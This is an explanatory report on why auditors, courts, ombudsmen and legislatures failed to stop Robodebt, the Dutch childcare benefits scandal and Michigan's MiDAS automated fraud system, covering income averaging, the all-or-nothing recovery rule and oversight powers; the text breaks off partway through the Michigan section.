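# Why no oversight body stopped Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and MiDAS

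## The three schemes and the bodies that could have checked them

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, MiDAS and Robodebt, governments used automated or partly automated systems to demand money back from people on benefits. The schemes operated in the Netherlands, the US state of Michigan and Australia respectively, between about 2005 and 2019. Many of the people who received demands owed nothing, or far less than the government claimed. All three places had auditors, courts, legislators and government lawyers. The Netherlands and Australia also had a privacy regulator and an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates complaints about government). Yet the shortest scheme lasted nearly two years and the longest well over a decade.

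### What each scheme did

In the Netherlands, the tax office paid parents a benefit towards childcare costs and checked afterwards whether they qualified. Between 2004 and 2019 it wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud and ordered them to pay back thousands of euros, sometimes over the smallest mistake, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*. The demands were so large because of the all-or-nothing rule, a reading of the law under which a parent who could not prove a small part of the costs lost the whole year's benefit. Dutch News also reports that the tax office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. It adds that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though this figure does not establish that the debts caused each removal. The Council of State,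 whose judges have the last word in benefit disputes, gave up the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, was a $47 million computer system that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to handle claims from October 2013. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reported that the state's technology department described the system as designed to run without human intervention. For almost two years, MiDAS issued fraud findings that no official had looked at, and each finding stopped the person's benefits and triggered a demand for repayment plus a heavy penalty. The agency itself ended the practice in August 2015, when it began to require trained staff to review every potential fraud case.

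There were more MiDAS fraud cases than people affected, because one person could face several findings. Michigan Public's *State review* gives 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) gives about 50,000 cases affecting about 40,000 residents. Two reviews produced different error rates, neither of which covers all the cases. In 2016 the state reviewed some of the automatic findings and judged 93% of those wrong. In a further review of about 28,000 cases, staff had reversed about 47.5% of those they had reached by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

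A Michigan fund that collects penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in late 2016, Michigan Public reported. The fund takes in money from both the rightly and the wrongly accused, so its growth doesn't show how much the state wrongly collected. By late 2016 the state had repaid $5.4 million. It later agreed to a $20 million settlement for approximately 3,000 people, which a court approved in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The settlement covered so few people because the state's Supreme Court had limited the case to those whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

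Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery programme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It had several official names, including the Online Compliance Intervention. Services Australia, the agency that DHS became, dates the first pilot to early 2015. DHS compared the earnings people had reported to it with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match, it told the person to explain. If the person gave no acceptable explanation, DHS assumed they had earned the money evenly over the period and based a debt on that average. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's leading barrister, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government then settled a test case in the Federal Court, and on 19 November 2019 a minister announced that DHS would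 stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

Published counts for Robodebt run from 381,000 people to 648,000. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved the first settlement of a class action, reports that the government asserted debts based on averaging against about 433,000 people and recovered money from 381,000 of them. The other 52,000 or so paid nothing. The figure of 648,000 covers everyone in the class action, including about 202,000 people whose debts DHS had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar records, and about 13,000 who had paid more than they turned out to owe. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* gives a looser estimate of 450,000 people affected.

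The court put the asserted debts at no less than 1.763 billion Australian dollars, of which the government had collected about $751 million. The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, gave slightly lower figures of $1.751 billion written off and $746 million refunded in its overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The first compensation settlement was worth $112 million, on top of the refunds. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach approved a second, with up to $475 million more for the people affected.

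### How income averaging produced false debts

Australian social security law ties each fortnight's payment to what the person earned in that fortnight, but DHS had only an income total from the tax office, often for a whole financial year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, describes how DHS used that total. DHS divided the year's income equally across 26 fortnights, compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight, and invited them to rebut any difference. Unless they did so, it demanded repayment of the benefit they would not have been entitled to on the averaged income.

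A simplified example shows where the false debt comes from. Someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and draws benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Suppose a person on benefit can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it (the "free area") and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. Real payments had other thresholds and more than one rate of reduction, but the arithmetic works the same way.

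| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight ($13,000 ÷ 26) | $500 | $500 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | no benefit claimed | $0 |
| Reduction after averaging | no benefit claimed | ($500 − $100) × 0.5 = $200 |
| False debt over the period | $0 | 13 × $200 = $2,600 |

This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging moves half of the earnings from fortnights when the person drew no benefit into fortnights when they earned nothing, so it creates a debt with no credit to cancel it. A second person who earned $500 every fortnight would have the same $13,000 on the tax record, and averaging would give the right answer for them. DHS cannot tell from the annual total alone which of the two it is dealing with.

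If the employer in the example had reported that the $13,000 covered only the first 13 fortnights, averaging over that period would have given $1,000 a fortnight and no debt. DHS did use the period that the employer declared, but the Royal Commission noted that employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year. Even accurate start and end dates would not have helped casual workers whose shifts varied from one fortnight to the next.

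Uneven earnings were common among people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University who analysed data for the Royal Commission, writes in Austaxpolicy that since 1980 Australia had changed its social security legislation more than 20 times to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. He told ANU Reporter (*Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*) that he had raised the problem with averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

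By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, according to the Royal Commission's overview on barnoldlaw. The department's own figures make it hard to accept officials' later claim that averaging was a last resort for people who would not supply better information. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact at all. Some letters went to old addresses. Others reached people who confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without being told that DHS would then average it. People who wanted to contest a debt might need payslips from five years earlier, but the DHS website, at least when the scheme began, told people to keep them for six months.

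Michigan employers report wages by the quarter, and MiDAS similarly spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed for the rest of the quarter could therefore appear to have been earning while receiving benefits. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of a federal appeals court ruling in a suit by claimants, attributes many false positives to these income-spreading rules.

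### What "automated" meant

Robodebt consisted of data matching and fixed rules. DHS had matched its records against the tax office's for years before 2015, but a mismatch then only started an inquiry. Compliance officers picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, read them, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt the government set out to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and it expected most cases to involve no official. From September 2016 DHS was sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. An earlier, manual version of the scheme had also treated the tax office total as enough to raise a debt when nobody replied,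 so the legal defect did not depend on the software, although automation made it easy to repeat on a large scale.

In Michigan the computer system went further and issued fraud findings itself. The agency had programmed it with what Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) calls logic trees, or chains of if-then rules. When the system found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain what had triggered it. Claimants who failed to return the form or ticked certain answers received fraud findings. Fraud ordinarily requires that somebody knowingly misstated something, but the system treated a failure to reply as fraud, even though people fail to reply for many other reasons, such as a changed address.

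The Dutch tax office used its computers at an earlier stage. A risk-scoring model ranked applications by how likely they were to contain errors or misuse, and officials checked the files that scored highest. People decided whether to stop benefits and reclaim money, under a legal rule that left parents little room for mistakes, but the model influenced who came under that rule. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and to law"), the 2024 report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, found that structural deficiencies in this kind of risk-based supervision had made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion, and that agencies had passed on risk scores without substantiating them. Review of each selected file by an official, which Michigan lacked, gave these parents very little protection.

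None of the three schemes needed advanced AI, so an outside body did not need much technical skill to find the main faults. A lawyer with the Social Security Act and one casual worker's payslips could have seen what was wrong with Robodebt's income averaging. The Dutch risk model is a partial exception, because a parent or judge looking at a single file could not tell why the model had selected it.

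### The oversight bodies and their powers

One part of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme covers the checks that might have prevented the scheme from continuing but "did not or could not". It examines government lawyers, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, the Ombudsman and the privacy regulator. Which of them "could not" depends on their legal powers. The tables below set out the powers of such bodies in each country while the schemes ran. They show what could prompt a body to act, what it could demand to see, and whether it could order a scheme to stop.

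**Netherlands**

| Body | What starts it | What it can demand to see | Can it order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ombudsman | A complaint, or its own decision | Documents and answers from the agency | No; it recommends |
| Court of Audit | Its own choice of subject, sometimes a request from parliament | Government accounts and records | No; it reports to parliament |
| District courts, then the Council of State | A parent's appeal | The file on that parent | It can annul the decision; the Council's reading of the law guides later cases |
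| Data Protection Authority | A complaint, or its own decision | Records, systems and premises | Yes, for data processing that breaks privacy law |
| Government lawyers | A request from a ministry or agency | What officials give them | No; they advise |
| House of Representatives | A vote of its members | Documents, and sworn witnesses in a full inquiry | It can help change the law or bring down a cabinet |
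| Ministers and state secretaries | Their own decision | Almost anything their officials hold | Yes, within the law |

**Michigan**

| Body | What starts it | What it can demand to see | Can it order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor General | The office's own audit plan or a legislator's request | Agency records | No; the office reports findings |
| Administrative law judges and state courts | A claimant's appeal or lawsuit | The claim file; in a lawsuit, wider evidence | A judge can reverse one finding; higher courts can bind the agency |
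| Federal courts | A lawsuit under federal law or the US Constitution | Evidence relevant to the suit | Yes, by injunction |
| Attorney General's lawyers | A request for advice, or a suit against the state | What the agency gives them | Not directly; they advise and defend the agency |
| State legislature | Its own hearings or bills | Witnesses and records | It can change the law |
| Governor and agency director | Their own decision | Almost anything the agency holds | Yes |
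| US Department of Labor | Its monitoring of state programmes | Reports and records that states must supply | No, but it can withhold federal money for running the programme |

**Australia**

| Body | What starts it | What it can demand to see | Can it order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | A complaint, or an "own motion" decision | Documents and answers, by formal notice if necessary | No; the Ombudsman recommends |
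| Auditor-General | The office's own choice of audits | Documents, evidence and premises | No; the office reports to parliament |
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | An application by the person with the debt | The department's papers on that debt | It can set aside that one debt |
| Federal Court | A lawsuit | Evidence relevant to the suit | Yes; it can declare a method unlawful |
| Information Commissioner (privacy) | A complaint, or the Commissioner's own decision | Documents and answers | Yes, for practices that breach privacy law |
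| Government lawyers | A request from a department | What the department gives them | No; they advise |
| Parliament | A vote of either house, for a committee inquiry | Witnesses and documents, though ministers may resist | It can change the law; a committee recommends |
| Ministers | Their own decision | Almost anything their department holds | Yes |

In all three places, the minister or agency head in charge of the scheme had the widest power to stop it and didn't need a complaint, lawsuit or vote to do so. In Australia and the Netherlands, ministers had also committed to the money the recoveries would bring in. The Australian government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from the budget package that contained Robodebt. The Dutch inquiry described agencies whose "business cases" gave them a reason to look for more fraud even where there was none.

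Ombudsmen and audit offices can act before anybody sues and can examine a whole programme instead of a single file, but they depend heavily on the agency they are examining. The power to demand a document is of limited use to an investigator who does not know that the document exists. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) suggest what the Australian Ombudsman had lacked. They included a legal duty on department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist an investigation, and an information power that the Auditor-General already had. The New Daily's *Stronger watchdog powers to prevent robodebt repeat* (2025) reported that Parliament passed a law with a duty to help the Ombudsman in February 2025, more than five years after averaging had ended.

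The Ombudsman also decides when to open an own motion investigation. It opened its first into Robodebt in early 2017. It began another, under section 5(1)(b) of the Ombudsman Act, with a formal notice on 19 February 2020 (Ombudsman's report, quoted in barnoldlaw 2021). By then, the government had already stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt.

A tribunal, unlike an ombudsman, can cancel a debt, but only for the person who applied. With some 433,000 people affected, a department could lose such cases for years and continue the scheme for everyone else. The Australian tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so one person's win did little to help the next. A higher court can settle the legal question for everyone if someone brings a case and the government does not end it before judgment. The Dutch Council of State had this power all along. According to Dutch News's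 summary of the inquiry's report, it used the power to uphold the all-or-nothing rule even after the disastrous consequences had become known. The Council also advises the government on bills, so it had a role in preparing the benefit laws it judged.

The two privacy regulators are the only watchdogs in the tables that can order an agency to stop something, but they oversee only the handling of personal data. That included one part of the Dutch affair, the tax office's use of nationality as a risk factor. In Robodebt, the regulator could look at how DHS matched tax records with benefit records, but the scheme's central defect lay in social security law, on which a privacy commissioner has no authority to rule.

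Government lawyers were in the best position to spot an unlawful scheme early. In Australia they did so in December 2014, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law did not support averaging. Such advice belongs to the department that asked for it and does not bind anyone. It is also normally confidential, so the public and the other bodies in the table will not learn of it unless someone discloses it.

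Legislatures have the greatest formal power after ministers. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry can compel witnesses to appear and answer under oath, and those who lie risk prosecution for perjury. But parliament had passed the childcare benefit laws itself, and members had pressed for tougher action on fraud. In Australia, a Senate committee made findings against Robodebt while the scheme was running, but the government did not have to act on them. A later Senate inquiry, whose report *Accountability and justice* was published in 2022, was still asking why the practice "only ended after the intervention of the courts".

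Michigan had no privacy regulator and no independent ombudsman for unemployment claims, but the US Department of Labor did supervise the state's unemployment insurance program. The department pays for the administration of state unemployment insurance and can withhold that money from a state that breaks federal requirements. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, argued in 2016 that the state had broken them by running a fully automated fraud system, Michigan Public reported. But the same money pays the staff who process everyone's claims, so withholding it would have hurt unemployed people in Michigan as well as the agency that ran the fraud system.

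## The Netherlands, 2005 to 2016: a strict law that courts and parliament upheld

The Dutch tax office began paying childcare benefit in 2005, eight years before Michigan switched on MiDAS and ten before Robodebt began. Parents bought care from a registered childcare centre or childminder, and the benefit covered part of the bill. It covered the largest share for parents with the lowest incomes. Parents had to pay the rest, called the personal contribution. The tax office belonged to the Ministry of Finance, but the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the conditions for the benefit and held its budget.

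Parents estimated their childcare costs for the coming year and received an advance after minimal checks, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), which constitutional lawyers at the Council of Europe wrote at the Dutch parliament's request. The tax office later calculated what parents were entitled to and reclaimed any excess. It sometimes did this as long as five years after the award because its computer system was inadequate until 2011, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry that heard ministers and officials under oath.

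A parent who misjudged their childcare by half an hour a day might owe €1,200 at the end of the year, a senior Social Affairs official told the House of Representatives inquiry, and about 15% of parents faced a high repayment demand despite meeting every condition. Ministers came to see large repayments as a normal side effect of advances, so they later found it harder to notice the debts caused by the all-or-nothing rule.

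### How a small gap in the paperwork cost a year's benefit

The rule came from reading two laws together. The Childcare Act based the amount of benefit on the parent's means and the cost of the care. The General Act on Means-Tested Benefits of 2005 required the parent to supply evidence, and its article 26 made the parent liable for "the entire amount of the recovery" if a revised benefit was lower than the advance.

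The tax office decided that a parent who could prove 95% of the costs was entitled to nothing, although neither law contained that rule. It treated proof that the parent had paid the full costs as a condition for receiving any benefit, so a gap in the proof reduced the entitlement for the whole year to zero. It then counted the entire advance as an amount to recover, all of which the parent owed under article 26.

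Suppose a year's childcare costs €10,000. The benefit covers €9,000 and the parent's own share is €1,000, but the parent can prove paying only €500 of that share. The proven payments then total €9,500, or 95% of the costs. A proportional method would let the parent keep 95% of the benefit.

| Method | Benefit the parent keeps | Amount the parent repays |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional recovery | €8,550 | €450 |
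| Recovery of the unproved contribution only | €8,500 | €500 |
| All-or-nothing rule | €0 | €9,000 |

The parent no longer has the €9,000, because it went to the childminder. The rule was hardest on the poorest parents, whose benefit was largest compared with their own contribution. In the example, the parent must repay nine times their contribution. An MP on the House of Representatives inquiry committee said some parents had to repay up to 25 times theirs. The tax office also applied the rule to administrative errors, such as a missing signature.

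In 2004, before parliament passed the law, the division of the Council of State that advises on bills recommended a hardship clause, which would have let the tax office depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused. According to the inquiry committee's paraphrase, it argued that the tax office had to work like a machine because it would be making so many payments. Members of the House drafted an amendment with a general hardship clause, but the House never voted on it. The Venice Commission notes that the law passed with a narrow clause about the treatment of people's assets. The Council for the Judiciary, which speaks for the courts, had warned that a hardship clause could lead to frequent appeals.

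### De Appelbloesem and the choice of the strict reading

In 2009 the tax office was investigating several childminding agencies for fraud. One of them, De Appelbloesem, had arranged "free" childcare, for which parents paid little or nothing themselves. The tax office asked the State Advocate, the government's outside lawyer, whether it could set these parents' benefit at zero. He advised it to set a lower benefit and judge each case on its merits. He also said the stricter reading, under which parents would get nothing, was defensible as long as they had a chance to show what they had paid. The tax office chose the strict reading. The House of Representatives inquiry found that it did not put the choice to ministers and instead looked to the courts for confirmation.

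The House took up the parents' cause early. In November 2010 it passed a motion asking the government to find out which parents were victims of fraudulent agencies, and to recover the money from the fraudsters and not from parents who had acted in good faith. Henk Kamp, the minister of social affairs, replied on 20 January 2011 that applicants were responsible for their own applications, even if they had trusted an agency to handle them, and that they could hold an agency that had deceived them liable under private law. The agency De Appelbloesem had gone bankrupt six months earlier. Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) for finance, had co-signed the letter and later testified that he had not known about the bankruptcy. The House debated childcare that May but took the matter no further.

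Weekers tried to spare these parents in 2012. In October his officials warned him that a large number of parents probably faced demands of about a normal annual salary. He asked for a plan to collect only the personal contributions and approved one that December. But on 19 December the Council of State upheld a decision to set a parent's benefit at zero because the parent had not proved full payment. Within weeks officials advised full recovery, and Weekers agreed. He told the House of Representatives inquiry that he had not felt able to depart from the highest court's interpretation of the law. The tax office began collecting in June 2013.

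### The Council of State's rulings

By then the Council's judges had been developing the rule for several years. S.E. Zijlstra, a law professor, traced their decisions in a paper for the House of Representatives inquiry. In 2008, in a case about housing benefit, they held that the benefits act contained no provision allowing the tax office to waive a demand. In 2011 they added that the office could not reduce one either. The same year they ruled that a childminding agreement that left out the hourly price, the number of hours and the duration did not count as an agreement, so the parent had no right to benefit. In 2013 they ruled that a parent who had not paid the personal contributions for 2008 and 2009 until that year had paid too late.

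The judges relied mainly on the wording of the benefits act. Under the general principle of proportionality in Dutch administrative law, the harm a decision does to a citizen may not be out of proportion to its purpose. But officials need not weigh a citizen's interests where another statute leaves no room for it, and the judges held that article 26 left none. In August 2013 they rejected a woman's appeal on this ground, although she told them the repayment had caused her significant financial hardship. They said prompt and complete payment was also necessary for practical reasons, because the tax office had to settle each year's benefit fairly soon after the year ended and check how people had used public money. Parents who invoked the right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights lost as well, because the judges did not regard an advance as the parent's property.

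The judges allowed a few exceptions. Rounding differences did not count against a parent. In March 2017 they ruled that if the tax office had unlawfully stopped a parent's advances partway through the year, the parent needed to prove payment only for the months before the stop. In April 2019 they overturned a zero award to a parent who had proved all but €115.44 of €11,891 in costs. These exceptions would probably not have helped the parent in the example, who was €500 short. The judges abandoned the rule in October 2019.

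Accounts differ on whether the tax office could have been more lenient in the meantime. Bert Marseille, a professor at the University of Groningen, told the House of Representatives inquiry he was convinced that the courts would have accepted a proportional method if the tax office had chosen one. Zijlstra thought this unlikely, because the judges had treated the main parts of the rule as binding law. Officials cited the rulings as the reason they could not change their approach, while the judges kept confirming the officials' reading of the law. Legal scholars might have interrupted this pattern, but they said almost nothing. Zijlstra found no published criticism of the rulings before 2018, when a tax adviser attacked them in a journal.

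### Why the appeals did not show the judges a pattern

The judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State) reviewed its own part in the affair in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases", 2021). The report describes how the tax office took separate decisions for each year and, within a year, on the advance, the entitlement, the recovery and the payment plan. Parents had to contest each decision separately. The decisions usually came one after another, so a judge rarely had them all in one case.

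Administrative judges also had no say over debt collection, which belonged to the civil courts, so they did not see much of the damage. The tax office refused a personal payment plan to anyone it considered guilty of "malice" or "gross negligence", and those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments. For the parent in the example, that would be €375 a month. Those who could not pay risked losing their car or their home. According to the House of Representatives inquiry, the tax office put 25,000 to 35,000 people in this category between 2012 and 2019. A later random check found the label unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020. The district courts, which heard the parents' first appeals, wrote in their own report that most of their judges had not known what happened during collection.

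The Raad van State review adds that many parents had no lawyer, and that the lower courts dismissed many appeals without considering them because the parent had missed a formal requirement, such as paying the court fee on time. Those who got further could generally win only on points they had raised. No parent complained on appeal about risk profiles or the use of nationality, presumably because parents did not know about them.

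These obstacles explain why judges did not see whole groups losing their benefit at once, or the tax office seizing people's belongings, but not why they upheld the strict rule. Its harshness was plain in any single file that contained both the sum the parent had failed to prove and the sum the tax office wanted back. Judges had also heard from parents about the consequences, as in the 2013 case. In its review, the Raad van State largely agrees. It defends the strict reading for parents who could prove nothing, but concludes that the division should have dropped it earlier for parents who could prove part of their costs, and apologises to them.

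The tone had been different in January 2021, when Bart Jan van Ettekoven (2021), the president of the judicial division, answered the parliamentary inquiry's criticism by calling it decidedly unusual for a committee of MPs to pass legal judgment on the highest administrative court. Aleid Wolfsen, the chairman of the Dutch Data Protection Authority, was harsher than the MPs. He accused the court of taking part in discrimination because it had apparently never noticed how many of the cases concerned people with dual nationality, as DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reported. His charge is harder to prove than the one about proportionality. A judge with one file had little reason to look for such a pattern, though the court as a whole could have compared its cases.

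The Council is both an adviser on legislation and a court. Its advisers had warned against passing the law without a hardship clause, and parliament ignored them. That warning did not lead the Council's judges to look for a milder reading of the law. They cited the absence of any power to waive or reduce a demand as a reason for ruling against parents. Critics of such double roles usually fear that judges will be reluctant to challenge laws their colleagues helped to shape, but in this case the colleagues had objected to the law's harshness.

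### The political drive against fraud

While the Council was settling the law, politicians were demanding tougher enforcement. In their 2010 agreement, the coalition parties promised to recover every wrongly awarded benefit, whatever the scale of the fraud. In 2011 the government raised the maximum fine for childcare benefit fraud to 100% of the sum involved. Weekers testified that, according to the briefing file he received on taking office, the Netherlands Court of Audit and the government's internal audit service had for years been pointing to considerable fraud and doubts about the legality of payments. The auditors had been looking for money that should not have been paid out, and their findings gave the tax office a reason to check harder.

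In spring 2013 the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect Dutch housing and healthcare benefits. The "Bulgarian fraud" did not involve childcare benefits, but the tax office ran those too. Weekers visited its staff and told them that enough was enough. He also wrote to the House that the new checks might affect law-abiding people, for example by delaying their payments. In June the cabinet set up a ministerial committee on fraud under the prime minister, Mark Rutte. In a letter to the House that autumn, the committee distinguished fraud from honest mistakes and called for proportionate action. According to the House of Representatives inquiry, the committee had virtually no influence on what the tax office was already doing.

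The tax office also had a savings target. Under a 2013 "business case", it received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to earn the money back each year by awarding less in benefits. Of this, €16.5 million came from the childcare budget of the Ministry of Social Affairs. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the Benefits department, told the House of Representatives inquiry that the ministries wanted to see a return and that he had reported on it regularly. In December 2018, his successor had to postpone 1,950 objections from citizens by six weeks because the staff who should have handled them had spent the previous months on checks to complete the business case.

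### CAF and the parents of one childminding agency

In August 2013 the tax office created the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to investigate "facilitators", people who organised fraud for others or made it possible. Colleagues or municipal health inspectors would report a suspicious agency, and CAF would visit it and make a recommendation. The Benefits department, which unlike CAF could stop benefits, often did so for every client of the agency at once, from a set future date. Parents had until then to prove their entitlement, and the department asked them for many documents. Officials sent no reminders, and under the all-or-nothing rule they could reclaim the whole year's benefit over a single missing item.

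The managers knew that this would harm innocent people. When they evaluated CAF in February 2014, its head described the clients of a suspect agency as 80% "bad" and 20% "good". He later testified that he had assumed these figures without any particular evidence. Peter Veld, the director general of the tax office, accepted the approach. The same month the managers lowered the threshold for stopping benefits from serious doubt to reasonable doubt. They also decided to tell politicians about the 20%. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, and the House of Representatives inquiry found no record of what happened to it.

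CAF's eleventh case concerned Dadim, a childminding agency. Municipal health inspectors had sent two reports about it in 2011. CAF visited sixteen childminders in late 2013. On 10 April 2014 the Benefits department decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents. The order came from a manager who also worked for CAF, and it contained little or no explanation. CAF did not inspect the agency itself until late May. It then consulted the tax investigation service and public prosecutors, who concluded there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim.

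The Benefits department nevertheless continued to treat the parents as suspects. The usual safeguard against such a mistake is to object to the agency and then appeal, but the tax office handled objections slowly, and its review was not independent of the official who had made the first decision. The National Ombudsman did not publish a report on the case until August 2017.

### How the tax office chose other files

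CAF selected parents because of the agency they used, while the risk-scoring model, which ran on the new computer system of 2011, selected individual applications for checks before payment. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications to estimate how likely a new one was to be wrong. It used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Officials checking a selected file could ask for more documents. In February 2014 the managers decided to use CAF's files as another source for selecting risky cases, so a suspicion about an agency could also influence whom the tax office checked next.

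No court or regulator had ruled on the model by the end of 2016. No parent raised it on appeal, so the Council of State did not consider it. The Data Protection Authority did not publish its findings until 2020.

The role of the risk model is easily overstated, since it did not select the CAF 11 parents and the all-or-nothing rule predates the new computer system. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, attributes the false fraud accusations against some 26,000 people to a policy built around an algorithm for detecting risk. It is unclear how many of the affected parents came under suspicion through the model, partly because the House of Representatives inquiry had no mandate to examine risk profiles. Bouwmeester's main argument, that weak control by parliament and the courts helped the affair to start and to last, does not depend on that number.

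### Warnings between two ministries

Lodewijk Asscher, who became minister of social affairs in 2012, had the authority to propose changing the law and received several warnings. In February 2013 his officials told him that the De Appelbloesem parents had to repay large sums and that the consequences were distressing. They advised him to leave the law alone, and he did. In August they reported a strong feeling within the ministry that full recovery was a very harsh penalty for people who had not known the rules. From December he received letters from and on behalf of De Appelbloesem parents, who had to repay between €8,000 and more than €30,000 each. He replied that he could not intervene in individual cases. Asscher told the House of Representatives inquiry that the highest court had sided with the tax office and that he regretted not having asked more questions.

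In September 2014 he responded to the high repayments by announcing a new system in which the government would pay childcare providers directly. Tjitske Siderius, an MP, pointed out that this would not help parents who were already in debt and proposed an independent investigation, but the House voted down her motion. Two years later some 20,000 parents had childcare benefit debts they could not pay off in the normal way. The cabinet dropped the new system in 2018.

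By then the tax office was also having doubts. In September 2014 the managers of its Benefits department decided they could award a proportional benefit to parents who had paid only part of their contribution. In November Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, wrote in the margin of a memo about another group of parents that he wondered why they had to repay everything. His officials proposed to the Ministry of Social Affairs that parents who had not paid their contribution should repay only that amount, except in cases of fraud. Wiebes promised to call Asscher if the ministry refused.

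Officials at Social Affairs rejected the proposal in January 2015 without showing it to Asscher. Veld, the head of the tax office, knew of the refusal by early February, but nobody told Wiebes, so he never made the call. The House of Representatives inquiry could not establish what happened to the Benefits managers' own decision, which they had reaffirmed that month. That year Wiebes heard of complaints from the Ombudsman about slow handling of objections and requests for payment plans, but these did not concern the all-or-nothing rule. In January 2016 he wrote on another document that he still thought it reasonable to reclaim only the contributions, even though he knew this was "not in line with the law".

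A few months later the Council of State asked the tax office to explain the rule in court. Its representatives replied that the law did not let them take account of what a parent had paid. They also said it would be undesirable to accept proof of, say, 95% of the costs as sufficient, because any such threshold would be arbitrary and parents might adjust their behaviour to it. On 8 June 2016 the judges ruled that the law did not allow a proportional benefit. They cited that judgment in 46 later cases.

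## Michigan, 2013 to 2026: automatic fraud findings, late audits and lawsuits

Michigan started using MiDAS two months after the Dutch tax office set up CAF. Dutch officials had to decide to stop a parent's benefit, but in Michigan a case could go from first suspicion to a seized tax refund without anyone at the agency reading it.

Much of what is known about how this worked comes from *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a federal lawsuit that unemployed people brought against agency officials and contractors. A December 2020 ruling in the case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan draws on the contracts and sworn testimony. No jury had weighed that evidence, and the witnesses contradict each other on some points.

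### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. When they differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had opted for paper received it by post and had 14 days to reply. People who had agreed to "go green" received it in their account on MiWAM, the agency's website, along with an email asking them to check the account, and had 10 days to reply. If no reply arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency.

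Replying did not always help, because some multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding even for people who indicated that they had not meant to give false information. MiDAS was not programmed to assess intent.

MiDAS usually issued its findings at night and sent out three documents. The first explained why the agency believed it had overpaid the person, for example because they had quit voluntarily. The second had the same title and form number, but said that the person had misled the agency and would receive nothing more on any current claim. The third listed the overpayments and added a penalty. The claimant then had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes with state agencies. The notices did not mention that people with a good reason could appeal late. After 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If the person did not pay, it had the state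 and federal tax authorities divert their tax refunds, and if that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

The penalty was twice the overpayment for sums under $500 and four times the overpayment for sums of $500 or more. Someone the agency had overpaid by $2,000 owed $10,000 before interest, including an $8,000 penalty. Because the rate doubled at $500, the total demanded rose from $1,497 on an overpayment of $499 to $2,500 on an overpayment of $500.

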